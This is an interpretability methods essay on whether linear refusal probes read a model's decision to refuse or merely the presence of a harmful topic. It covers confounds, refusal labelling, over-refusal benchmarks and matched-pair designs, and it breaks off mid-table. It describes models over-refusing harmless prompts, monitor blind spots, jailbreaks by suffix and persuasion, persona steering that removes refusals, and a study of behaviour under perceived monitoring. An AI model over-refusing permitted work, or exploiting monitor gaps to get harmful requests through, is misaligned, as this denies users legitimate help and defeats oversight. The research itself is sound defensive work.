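# Testing whether a refusal probe reads the decision to refuse or the presence of a harmful topic

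## What a refusal probe is and what else it could be reading

A refusal probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate whether the model will refuse a request. Chat models are trained to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Researchers build refusal probes to study what that training did inside the model, and a developer could run one as a monitor, since its score is ready before the model starts writing. Researchers usually train such a probe on harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless requests that it answers, but these two sets differ in much more than whether the model refuses. A probe that separates them perfectly may be responding to the model's decision, the request's harmfulness, its subject, or habits of wording found in only one of the datasets.

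### Activations and the classifiers that read them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models discussed here. Each layer adds to a token's vector the output of an attention module, which brings in information from the tokens up to that point, and the output of a small network, which processes the token by itself (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*). The vector is therefore a running total, called the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is the activation that a probe takes as input.

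Attention gives each token information only about itself and the tokens before it, so researchers read from the end of the request. A chat model has two such positions, because the software wraps every request in a chat template, a fixed set of markers showing where the user's turn starts and stops and where the reply should begin. The final instruction token is the last token of the user's own words, and the final template token is the last of the markers that follow. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, looks for the refusal decision at the final template token because it is the last token the model processes before it starts to answer.

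A linear probe uses a vector of weights w and a single number c to compute w·h + c for an activation h, then converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and c until the probabilities agree with the labels. The probe picks one direction in the space of activations and measures how far along it each prompt's activation lies. A simpler method, with no fitting, subtracts the average activation of one group of prompts from the average activation of another. The result is called a difference-in-means direction, and the projection of a new activation onto it is the score.

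The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Two refused prompts and two answered ones make four refused-answered pairs, and a probe that scores the refused prompt higher in three of them has an AUROC of 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC needs no threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores. What it means depends on which prompts the researcher chose as positives and negatives.

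### The usual recipe

The standard procedure goes back to Arditi and colleagues (2024), and researchers still use it. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. The procedure, including the filtering researchers commonly add, runs as follows.

1. Collect harmful requests from benchmark sets such as AdvBench or HarmBench, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a large set of everyday instructions.
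2. Run the model on all of them and drop the prompts on which it misbehaves, that is, the harmful requests it answers and the harmless ones it refuses.
3. Pass each remaining prompt through the model in its chat template and record the activation at the final template token, layer by layer.
4. Subtract the average activation of the harmless prompts from that of the harmful prompts, and check the resulting direction on prompts held back for the purpose. (To get a fitted probe, train a linear classifier on the same two sets.)

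The sets don't need to be large. *Beyond a Single Direction*, a 2026 study of refusal in a reasoning model, used 100 harmful instructions from four benchmarks and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. The model refused all 100 harmful instructions, as well as the 100 kept for testing. The harmful example prompts in *COSMIC* (2025), which presents a method for finding refusal directions, also elicit refusal, and the harmless ones do not.

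Filtering removes mislabelled prompts, which would blur the direction if they were included in the average. For example, a prompt may be labelled "refusal" even though the model answered it. But the removed prompts were the only ones in which the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one, so the remaining labels match harmfulness as exactly as they match refusal.

Published work describes similar directions and probes as measuring either refusal or harmfulness. Goel and colleagues subtract activations on harmless requests from activations on harmful ones and call the result a refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson subtracts activations for requests the model complied with from activations for those it refused, but uses the same name and credits the same 2024 work. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) fits a linear probe to harmful and harmless labels, much as someone building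 a refusal probe would, but describes the probe as measuring harmfulness recognition and treats support for refusal as a distinct quantity. According to Zhao and colleagues, earlier papers often assumed that the refusal direction encodes harmfulness, and even interpreted removing it as making the model think a request is harmless. The researchers who introduced the method were more careful, choosing the name for convenience and allowing that the direction might represent harm, danger, or nothing a person could name.

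### Four signals that change together

A refusal probe is named for the refusal decision, which is whether the model will decline the request, as its response then shows. That decision may not be a single signal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. Directions for refusals over safety and content policy were closer to one another than to those for refusals over a missing capability or an underspecified request. A probe trained and tested only on refusals of harmful requests therefore covers only part of the behaviour.

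The probe could also be reading the model's harmfulness judgment, its internal assessment that a request would cause harm, whether or not it then refuses. Zhao and colleagues argue that models represent this judgment separately from the decision to refuse, and that the two show most clearly at different tokens. In ordinary refused requests the two occur together, and one presumably helps cause the other, so they are hard to separate from such requests alone.

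A sensitive topic is a subject such as weapons, drugs or hacking. It can occur in both harmful and harmless requests, but in the usual training data it rarely occurs in harmless ones. The sample prompts in *COSMIC*, for example, include a harmful request for a guide to making malware and a harmless request for animals with hollow bones. A probe that responded to any mention of crime would do very well on such data without detecting intent or refusal. In practice, people also write about sensitive topics without asking for anything harmful. The disclosures that Goel and colleagues studied are highly sensitive, but the writer is typically expressing distress and not asking for harmful help. Some models still decline to engage. Across three datasets, Phi-4-mini refused, deflected or failed to engage with 20.9 to 28.4% of such posts and Llama-3.1-8B with 9.5 to 18.9%, while most of the eight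 models did so very rarely.

A refusal probe could also be reading surface cues, which are words, sentence forms or dataset habits that distinguish the classes without regard to harm or refusal. These are perhaps the easiest candidate to overlook. *COSMIC* prints five sample prompts from each class. Four of the five harmless prompts contain a number ("five factors", "3 examples"), and none of the harmful ones does, so a classifier that looked only for numbers would sort nine of the ten correctly. Ten prompts are too few to establish that this pattern holds across the full datasets, but they show that a simple cue may be enough to separate the classes.

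Crossing harm with refusal gives four groups of prompts, and one request from each will make them concrete:

- **Refused harmful:** a user asks for a guide to making malware, and the model declines.
- **Complied harmful:** a user wraps the same request in a persuasive story about research, and the model goes along with it.
- **Refused harmless:** a user asks how to kill the lights in a room, and an over-cautious model balks at the verb.
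- **Complied harmless:** a user asks for a short description of a beach and gets one.

The recipe keeps the malware request and the beach prompt. It discards the persuasive story and the question about the lights, which belong to the mismatch groups, where the model answers a harmful prompt or refuses a harmless one.

### Why accuracy cannot separate them

Suppose that harm in a request adds a vector u to the activation, and that a coming refusal adds a vector v. Let b be the average activation for harmless prompts that the model complies with. Harmful prompts that it refuses then average b + u + v, and the subtraction in the last step of the recipe returns u + v. The training data determine only this sum, so we can't tell from them how much comes from harm and how much from refusal. They are equally consistent with harm contributing everything and refusal nothing, or the reverse. If topic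 also adds a vector t and surface cues add a vector s, the recipe returns u + v + t + s, and there are even more ways to divide the sum.

A made-up example shows how this affects a probe's classifications. Suppose u and v are perpendicular, and a prompt's score is the dot product of u + v with the prompt's displacement from b. In one hypothetical model, harm has length 2 and refusal has length 1, and in another the lengths are reversed.

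| Group | Average activation | Score if harm is 2, refusal 1 | Score if harm is 1, refusal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful | b + u + v | 5 | 5 |
| Complied harmful | b + u | 4 | 1 |
| Refused harmless | b + v | 1 | 4 |
| Complied harmless | b | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who has only the top and bottom rows sees values of 5 and 0 in both models and sets the threshold halfway, at 2.5. Both probes separate the training groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. In the model where harm is the longer vector, the probe flags harmful prompts the model complied with and passes harmless prompts it refused, so it works as a harm detector. In the other model, the probe tracks refusal. More data from the same two groups will not help the researcher tell the two probes apart, and neither will a held-out test set filtered in the same way.

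The two-vector model simplifies by assuming that harm contributes the same vector whether or not the language model refuses, and by ignoring how real prompts scatter around their group averages. A fitted classifier will also weight u and v according to that scatter, so its direction may not be exactly u + v, but nothing in the fitting favours refusal over harm. The assumption that the vectors are perpendicular has some empirical support. Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction separately and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 between them, where 0 is perpendicular and 1 is parallel, although they took the two from different tokens. Adding a refusal direction to a language model's activations can make it refuse, but this doesn't show that the direction represents the decision to refuse, because a harm signal that feeds into refusal could have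 the same effect.

### What depends on the answer

Whether the probe reads refusal or topic doesn't matter if it only has to separate refused malware requests from beach descriptions. It matters when the probe is used on other prompts, as a deployed monitor certainly will be. A monitor that tracks topic would flag a security engineer documenting malware, a pharmacist checking a lethal dose, and people who disclose suicidal thoughts. Goel and colleagues point out that refusing to engage with people who disclose suicidal thoughts can itself be the safety failure.

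A monitor that tracks refusal fails in the opposite way. It gives no warning when the model complies with a harmful request, which is when an operator most needs one. In three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues found that harmful prompts the model accepted had activations at the final template token that were closer, on average, to those of accepted harmless prompts than to those of refused harmful ones. A probe at that position would tend not to flag the accepted harmful prompts.

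The same researchers built a detector meant to follow harm instead. It flags a request if the activation at the final instruction token is closer to the average for harmful prompts than to the average for harmless ones. Among harmful requests that the model had accepted, it flagged 93.9% for Llama 2, 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe inputs, flagged 45.5%, 37.3% and 59.4% of the same requests. The detector did far better than Llama Guard 3 on Llama 2 but slightly worse on Qwen2, where it missed nearly half of the harmful requests. A probe that followed the refusal decision perfectly would have flagged none of these requests, because the model refused none of them.

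Some users, such as developers who want to catch over-refusals before they reach a customer, still need a probe that predicts whether the model will refuse, even when the model has misjudged the request. The harm detector is unsuited to this. Given harmless prompts that the three models had refused, it classified between 78.5% and 100% of them as harmless. Those classifications were correct, but they gave no warning of the refusals.

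## Sorting prompts by harmfulness and by what the model did

To tell whether a probe detects harm or refusal, a researcher needs prompts from all four groups, each labeled for harm and for refusal. The harm label depends only on the prompt, but the refusal label must come from the response of the model being probed, because one model often answers a prompt that another refuses.

### Why refusal labels don't transfer between models

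In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and gave them to three models. They ran two models both with and without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). They labeled every response by hand as a full refusal, a partial refusal or compliance.

| Model and set-up in 2023 | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
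|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, guardrail system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

The models also refused different prompts. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that put a violent or criminal act in a safe setting such as a video game, while GPT-4 fully refused none of them. Most of the questions GPT-4 refused were about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. A set of harmless prompts chosen because Llama 2 refused them would therefore consist largely of prompts that GPT-4 answers.

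Changing the system prompt alone moved dozens of prompts from one group to another, and the chat template matters too. When Zhao and colleagues removed the template tokens that follow the request, refusals of AdvBench's harmful prompts fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. So the responses used for labelling have to come from prompts formatted the same way as those used to collect the activations.

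Harm labels usually come with the benchmark, but people disagree about some prompts. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, pooled 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks and put 1,149 of them in a controversial tier, separate from 5,914 benign and 601 harmful ones. A probe study can do the same and leave the contested prompts out of its four groups. Whoever assigns the harm label should not see the response, since a refusal makes a request look worse. Jordan withheld the responses when asking pairs of models whether a full answer to each prompt would provide something usable, such as a procedure or a script. Two models from one company agreed on 92.0% of 2,490 prompts. Two from different companies agreed on 75.9% of 399 cases in which the tested model wavered between refusing and answering. The lower figure may come from mixing companies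 or from the borderline prompts, but it is a reason not to rely on a single model's judgement.

### What counts as a refusal

The easiest way to label refusals is to search the response for stock phrases. Zhao and colleagues compiled a list of common ones, such as "Sorry, I cannot", and counted any response that contained one as a refusal. This works if the model always refuses in the same words. GPT-4 nearly always did in 2023, but Röttger and colleagues found that the other models' refusals were often long and varied. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) uses a looser version, which converts the opening of the response into a vector and counts the response as a refusal if that vector is similar enough to a stored refusal template.

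Either version can miss a refusal that avoids the usual wording. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, asked one of their fine-tuned models how to blow up a house. It replied that this was illegal and dangerous and recommended professional help. Matching against a list of apologies would count this refusal as compliance. A safety classifier can't replace phrase matching, because a refusal is harmless text and the classifier can't distinguish it from a harmless answer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that on fine-tuned Gemma models, Llama Guard 3 usually gave lower over-refusal rates than phrase matching did.

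A judge model reads the prompt and the response and assigns a class. The judge that comes with OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, has three classes: direct answer, direct refusal and indirect refusal, in which the model evades the request without openly declining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses this judge unchanged and counts both kinds of refusal. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) uses XSTest's classes instead and counts only full refusals. By that rule, Llama 2 with its original system prompt refused 38% of the safe prompts, compared with 59.6% if partial refusals also count.

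The judge's instructions matter as much as the classes. Kim and Kim compared three automatic labellers with human readers on 550 responses from a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Labeller | Kappa with human labels | Compliance on XSTest | Compliance on OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | – | 74% | 58% |
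| Judge with strict instructions | 0.81 | 71% | 60% |
| WildGuard | 0.60 | 79% | 68% |
| Judge with looser instructions | 0.48 | 81% | 75% |

OKTest is a set of 300 harmless questions that contain sensitive words. The looser judge had labelled 98.33% of 120 responses correctly in an earlier check, so a high score on clear cases is weak evidence of accuracy on unclear ones. This test was hard because Kim and Kim had trained the model to explain dangers without a formal refusal. Each reader also labelled different responses, so we don't know how often two readers would have agreed.

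In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) used WildGuard, a classifier for moderating conversations with language models, to label separately whether each response to XSTest refuses and whether it contains harmful content. The second label matters for the complied harmful group because a response can be harmless without being a refusal. A model asked for malware may misunderstand, ramble or offer general security advice. The prompts that most clearly belong in the group are those whose responses don't refuse and do contain harmful content.

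Researchers need to decide how to label deflections and partial answers before training the probe. Röttger and colleagues counted a suggestion to decorate a piñata instead of smashing it as a full refusal, because it leaves the question unanswered. They counted a reply that a nonsensical question has no sensible answer as compliance. Kim and Kim describe a model that, when asked how to shoot a goal in football, apologised for having no physical abilities and then listed some tips. They call this pseudo-compliance and count it as a refusal. Jordan uses four classes (complied, partial, refused and clarify) and accepts a label only when two judge models from companies other than the tested model's agree on it. Jordan also separately logs requests that the provider's safety classifier blocked. These blocks are not the model's decision, so there is no reason to expect a probe on its activations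 to predict them.

Partial refusals make probes harder to evaluate. On XSTest's figurative questions, such as how to kill time at an airport, Llama 2 often refused the literal meaning and then answered the intended one. A probe at the final template token could correctly detect the coming refusal but be marked wrong, because a judge who reads the whole response may label it as compliance. The simplest approach is to leave partial refusals out of training and report the probe's scores on them separately.

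### From a single reply to a refusal rate

Models normally choose each token partly at random, so a model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. Röttger and colleagues removed this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose its most likely next token. Each prompt then has one stable label, but the label doesn't show how close the model came to doing the opposite.

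Jordan kept the randomness and measured it by drawing four more replies to every prompt outside the harmful tier that a model had refused on a first pass, 18,072 conversations in all. A prompt counted as movable for a model if the judges agreed on at least three of the four replies and found both a refusal and a non-refusal among them. Each of the six models had between 9 and 144 such prompts.

The refusal rate over many runs is a better target for a probe than any single reply. The activation at the final template token depends only on the prompt, so the probe gives the same score on every run, whether or not the model goes on to refuse. At best, the score can follow the refusal rate. Four runs give only a rough estimate of that rate. A prompt that the model refuses half the time will produce four identical outcomes with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one time in eight. With ten runs, this happens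 about once in 500. Every prompt should get the same number of runs. Repeating only the prompts that the model refused at first suited Jordan's purpose, but it misses those that the model usually refuses and happened to answer the first time.

A researcher can then fill the four groups with prompts that the model almost always or almost never refuses. Prompts that it refuses only some of the time provide an extra test, since a probe that reads the decision to refuse should give them intermediate scores.

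### Where the mismatch groups come from

XSTest is the usual source of harmless prompts that models refuse. Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 safe prompts for each of ten types, each a single question in English. Some contain a word with a second, dangerous meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") or a violent figure of speech. Others ask for definitions, ask about historical events, or use a dangerous verb with a harmless target, as in gutting a fish. The researchers also made 200 unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible.

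OR-Bench is far larger, with roughly 80,000 prompts in its main set, 1,319 in its hard subset by Jordan's count, and a third subset of toxic prompts. *Trust The Typical* (2026) draws 5,000 safe prompts from the main set and the hard subset, and 600 harmful ones from the toxic subset. A collection this large needs checking by hand, because any harmful prompt in the harmless part would be put in the wrong group. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* uses 962 manually filtered OR-Bench prompts in ten sensitive categories.

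Zhao and colleagues used SORRY-Bench to find harmful prompts that their models would answer, because the models refused almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, another standard set of harmful requests. SORRY-Bench sorts unsafe requests into 44 classes across four domains. Kim and Kim's fine-tuned models likewise complied with 19 to 30% of SORRY-Bench but at most 5% of AdvBench. The requests that models answer are concentrated in certain classes, however, so answered harmful prompts may also differ from refused ones in topic and severity.

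This group can also include jailbreaks, which are rewordings or additions meant to get a harmful request past a model's refusals. However, jailbreaks change the text of the prompt, and their effects differ by method. On Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues' harm detector flagged every successful jailbreak that used an adversarial suffix (a string of tokens optimised to draw out an answer), but only 41.6% of those that used persuasion. A study that includes jailbreaks should therefore record which method produced each prompt.

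The refused harmless group has become hard to fill. In August 2026 Jordan tested six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that they refused between 0.4 and 2.8% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, or one to seven prompts. The same models refused 15.2 to 45.2% of FalseReject, a newer set built for the same purpose, so over-refusal has not disappeared. Outside researchers can't read these models' activations, but open models can pose the same problem. *Dialectics of Alignment* reports that Mistral-7B refused 1.33% of 913 prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset, or about 12, although the paper's cautious similarity threshold may have missed a few refusals. Some open models also refuse too few harmful prompts. Kim and Kim found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the prompts in a benchmark of harmful requests.

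One remedy is to screen thousands of prompts from several hard sets and keep whatever the model refuses. Another is to make the model more cautious, with a guardrail prompt or fine-tuning. The guardrail prompt in the 2023 XSTest study raised Mistral's full refusals from 2 to 24 of the 250 safe prompts. Fine-tuning can have a larger effect. One of Kim and Kim's fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 39% of XSTest's safe prompts. After either change, the probe's results describe the altered model and may not hold for the original.

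### When a word in the request causes the refusal

XSTest's prompts rely on alarming words, so the words themselves may cause the refusal. Kim and Kim tested this by controlling which words a model had seen together with refusals. They fine-tuned four base models, which had no chat or safety training, on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful queries each. In the baseline version, the response to every harmful query explained the danger without formally declining.

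They then made five more versions of the training data, one for each of the words *drug*, *kill*, *money*, *steal* and *shoot*. In each version they added a refusal statement to the roughly 51 responses whose query contained the chosen word and left the others unchanged. They gave each trained model 50 harmless queries for each of the five words. The table averages the published compliance rates over the five words.

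| Base model | No refusal statements | Statements attached to the word in the query | Statements attached to a different word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8% | 61.2% | 72.3% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 76.0% | 56.4% | 70.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.8% | 47.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.2% | 44.4% | 52.5% |

In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and word, compliance on the word's queries was lowest when the refusal statements were attached to that word, and in the other two it tied for lowest. Compliance on the other words also fell, by an average of 8.6 points in Gemma, although Kim and Kim describe it as comparable to the baseline. In Llama, compliance on *money* queries dropped from 60% to 42% whichever of the other four words had the statements, and to 36% when *money* had them. Individual results are coarse because each is based on 50 queries, so one query changes compliance by two points.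 Llama's fall on *kill* queries, from 82% to 76%, is a difference of three queries.

A separate test by the same researchers complicates the explanation. They began every explanatory response to a harmful query with "Thank you for asking!" instead of a refusal statement. Llama's compliance on XSTest's safe prompts still fell from 71% to 44%, nearly as low as the 39% with a standard refusal. Any fixed opening that appears only in responses to harmful queries may become associated with the wording of those queries.

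The keyword experiment shows that training can make a word cause refusal, but not that any released chat model has learned such a link. Llama 2's refusals of questions about video games suggest that some models have. Where the link exists, topic helps cause the decision to refuse and is not just a confound, so a probe that responds to the word may be detecting an early step in that decision. Removing all topic information from the activations could then remove part of what the researcher wants to measure.

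Detecting the word *kill* is different from detecting the decision to refuse. After training with refusal statements attached to *kill*, Llama still answered 76% of the harmless *kill* queries, so a probe that predicted refusal whenever the word appeared would be wrong on those queries. To tell which of the two a probe detects, the researcher has to compare prompts that all contain the word but differ in whether the model refuses.

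### When each group has its own dataset

The convenient way to fill the four groups is to take each from a benchmark known for that kind of prompt, and Zhao and colleagues came close to doing this. They took the harmful prompts that the model refused from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, many of the harmful prompts it complied with from SORRY-Bench, and the harmless prompts it refused from XSTest. Much of the group of harmless prompts it complied with came from Alpaca, and the group also included the XSTest prompts that the model had answered. With such groups, a probe can sort prompts by recognising the dataset, for example by telling XSTest's questions from Alpaca's instructions.

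This choice may affect the study's main comparison, in which prompts grouped by harm at the final instruction token and by refusal at the final template token. Without the template, the models accepted many AdvBench prompts, so the accepted harmful prompts for the instruction token could come from the same benchmarks as the refused ones. With the template, the models accepted almost none, and the researchers had to use prompts from SORRY-Bench. Some of the difference between the two tokens could therefore come from the change of dataset. That would fit the harm detector's many misses on Llama 3 and Qwen2, since the accepted harmful requests in that test came from SORRY-Bench. The study's steering experiments are separate evidence that harm and refusal differ.

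The first remedy is to draw each group from several sources and to use each source in several groups. XSTest and OR-Bench both contain harmful and harmless prompts, and each kind can be split further by whether the model refused or complied. The researcher runs every source through the model, sorts the prompts by these two labels, and counts how many from each source fall in each group. If nearly all the refused harmless prompts come from XSTest, the harmless prompts the model complied with should include plenty from XSTest too. Capping the number of prompts taken from any one source keeps a large set such as OR-Bench from dominating the data.

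The second is to hold back whole sources for testing, training on all but one and repeating until each has been left out once. A random split puts prompts from the same datasets on both sides, so a probe can score well by recognising the datasets. Performance can drop sharply on an unseen source. On an OpenAI moderation dataset that was new to it, the Qwen2 version of Zhao and colleagues' harm detector caught between 20.0% and 50.9% of the harmful texts, depending on the category. After the researchers added a few examples from that dataset to the detector's harmful average, such as 50 from the sexual category, it caught between 83.3% and 94.7%.

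The detector may have recovered because it learned kinds of harm missing from its first examples, which is plausible since the same researchers found that harmfulness directions vary by category. Or it may have learned to recognize texts from this dataset. The reported rates can't distinguish these explanations because they cover only harmful texts, and a detector that flagged everything from the dataset would score just as well on those. A held-out source is therefore most useful when it contains both groups the probe has to tell apart.

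## Building pairs that hold the topic fixed

Drawing each group from several datasets makes it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising the dataset, but the groups can still differ in subject. Writing the prompts in pairs controls for subject more tightly. A matched topic pair keeps the subject and most of the wording but changes the requested action from harmful to harmless. A same-request pair keeps the request word for word and changes the context, such as the system prompt, so that the model refuses in one case and answers in the other.

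### Same topic, different action

"Write an email that gets employees to reveal their passwords" and "Write an email that warns employees not to reveal their passwords" share a subject, a sentence form and most of their words. A probe that responded only to the mention of passwords would give them equal scores. Suppose again that harm, refusal, topic and surface cues each add a vector (u, v, t and s) to the activation. Both prompts contain t and nearly the same s, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels t and nearly all of s, leaving a difference that depends on how the model responds.

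| The model's responses | What differs within the pair | What it means if the harmful prompt scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the harmful prompt, answers the harmless one | Harm and refusal together | The probe follows harm, refusal or both |
| Answers both | Harm only | The probe follows harm, or leftover wording |
| Refuses both | Harm only | The probe follows harm, or leftover wording |
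| Answers the harmful prompt, refuses the harmless one | Harm and refusal in opposite directions | The probe follows harm more than refusal, or leftover wording |

When two prompts share a topic and the model refuses only one, topic can't explain why the probe separates them. But the difference between their activations still reflects both harm and refusal. Pairs where the model refuses both prompts or answers both are more useful here, because only harm changes. A probe that follows refusal should give both prompts about the same score. The researcher should confirm over many runs that the model refuses the two prompts at the same rate.

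The harm labels alone don't show which row of the table a pair belongs to. Reblitz-Richardson built 42 "request-twins", matched requests that should get opposite moral judgments, and used them to study refusal in OLMo-3-7B. On a separate set of requests graded by severity, that model refused only about 17% of the most harmful ones, while Llama-3.1-8B refused nine out of ten harmful requests in the same study. The same pairs could therefore fall mostly in the second row for OLMo-3 and mostly in the first for Llama.

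### Same request, different decision

Suppose a user asks what dose of a sedative would be lethal. A model might refuse when its system prompt describes a homework helper and answer when the prompt describes a tool for hospital pharmacists. The request is the same in both cases, so neither its topic nor its wording can explain a difference in the probe's score.

Some added text changes how harmful a question is, even when the topic stays the same. Telling the model that the user is a pharmacist makes the question less dangerous, so the model's judgment of harm may change along with its decision. An instruction to decline all medical questions changes the decision without changing the danger, so it separates decision from harm more cleanly. But refusing because of a scope rule may be different from refusing for safety, and different kinds of refusal can have different directions in the activations.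 A study that uses both kinds of text can check whether the probe's score changes with the decision in each case.

Added text often fails to change the decision. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) sorted about 2.4 million responses by what the model did. The refusal rate was 20.8% under system prompts meant to produce refusals, compared with 15.5% under other system prompts. System prompts meant to produce answers raised compliance from 43.0% to 49.0%. A researcher who labeled every response under a "refuse" prompt as a refusal would therefore mislabel nearly four in five of them. Both responses to a request need labels based on what the model did, and only requests whose outcome changed can serve as pairs. These will tend to be borderline requests, so the results may not hold for requests that the model refuses under any system prompt.

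A probe can also separate the two halves of every pair by detecting which system prompt precedes the request. For example, *PRISM* (2026), a study of whether models behave differently when they believe they are being trained, put the same 50 borderline requests to models under two system prompts. One described the conversation as private, and the other contained a warning paragraph. The prompts differed in whether anyone was monitoring, whether the conversation would affect training, and how the instructions were worded. A probe that told these conditions apart could be responding to any of the three differences.

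Using several wordings for each condition helps, and so does making sure that every system prompt produces both refusals and answers. A crossed design goes further by combining two factors so that neither alone predicts the right answer. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) uses one to study software that checks cases against written rules, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. Deleting the rule or swapping it for another left detection accuracy unchanged for every activation probe and guard model tested. Some of the guards never receive the rule, so changing it couldn't affect them. One that does receive it identified the governing clause 91 to 95% of the time, yet its verdict barely changed when a permissive clause replaced that clause. The fast detectors also failed the crossed test, which combined two rules with two scenarios,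 and only step-by-step reasoning passed it.

The same design works for refusal if the model responds as follows:

| Stated authorization | Asks for the lethal dose of a sedative | Asks how to open a lock without its key |
|---|---|---|
| The user is a hospital pharmacist | Answers | Refuses |
| The user is a licensed locksmith | Refuses | Answers |

Each request and each authorization appears once in a refused prompt and once in an answered one. If a probe's score were just the sum of one number for the authorization, a₁ or a₂, and one for the request, r₁ or r₂, the two refused prompts would have the same total score as the two answered ones, a₁ + a₂ + r₁ + r₂. The refused prompts therefore couldn't both score above both answered ones. A linear probe that separates them must be using something the model computed from the combination of authorization and request. That could still be a judgment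 of harmfulness rather than the decision to refuse, because a question about a lethal dose is more worrying from a locksmith than from a pharmacist.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, changed the decision without changing the prompt. They gave two models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, first normally and then while adding a vector for a compliant persona to the activations. Refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen2.5-7B. This comes close to a set of same-request pairs without a textual cue.

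Zhong and Li's persona steering doesn't yet test a refusal probe, because they didn't score one. Many of the pairs would also be unusable. Only 42.2% of the steered Llama responses gave harmful content, and another 56.2% neither refused nor gave any, typically because they were incoherent or off topic. The persona vector also had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so adding it lowers the score along that direction whether or not the decision changes. A probe that reads the prompt at a layer before the vector is added gets the same input in both conditions, so it gives a request the same score whether the model refuses or answers.

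### Ranking within pairs and across them

There are two ways to score a probe on matched topic pairs, and they can give very different results. Pair ranking is the share of pairs in which the harmful prompt scores above its own partner, with half credit for ties. Pooled AUROC ignores the pairing and compares every harmful prompt with every harmless one. Consider three pairs:

| Pair | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
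|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Drugs | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Lying | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The probe scores the harmful prompt higher in all three pairs, so pair ranking is 1. The pooled score compares every harmful prompt with every harmless one, which makes nine comparisons. The harmful weapons prompt scores higher than all three harmless prompts, the harmful drugs prompt scores higher than two, and the harmful prompt about lying scores higher than one. Pooled AUROC is therefore 6/9, or about 0.67. No single threshold gets more than four of the six decisions right. A threshold of 0.85 gets four by flagging one harmful prompt and none of the harmless ones, and thresholds of 0.55 and 0.25 also get four.

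In this example, harm raises the score by 0.1, while a change of topic moves it by 0.3 or 0.6. Pair ranking shows that the probe responds to something besides topic, since a probe that responded only to topic would score both requests in every pair equally and get 0.5. Pooled AUROC shows that topic has the larger effect. A deployed monitor has to use the pooled scores, because real requests arrive without a harmless counterpart for comparison.

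Perfect pair ranking is also easier to get by accident. If every harmless prompt contains a cue that its partner lacks, a probe that responds even slightly to that cue can rank all the pairs correctly. Papers should therefore report both scores, along with the errors at a chosen threshold.

### *The Entanglement Wall*

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) reports the largest test described here, which applied probes trained on the usual broad data, unchanged, to 450 matched topic pairs. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each one by hand. He counted a request as harmful only if fulfilling it would materially help someone cause harm, so dangerous vocabulary alone wasn't enough. The pairs form four cohorts of 70, 120, 217 and 43. The 70-pair cohort, Twin-70, is the main one because Schwarz generated it separately and first reviewed it without knowing which member of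 each pair was supposed to be harmful.

For each of five models, Schwarz computed a difference-in-means direction from 100 harmful AdvBench requests and 100 harmless Alpaca ones. The score used the largest value that each component of the activation reached anywhere in the request, and the requests had no chat template. Schwarz set the threshold at the fifth percentile of the scores of another 100 harmful requests, so that it would catch about 95% of harmful requests. The broad test used 320 further AdvBench requests and XSTest's 250 safe prompts.

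| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, Twin-70 | Pairs in the right order | Harmless requests flagged | Error after resetting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
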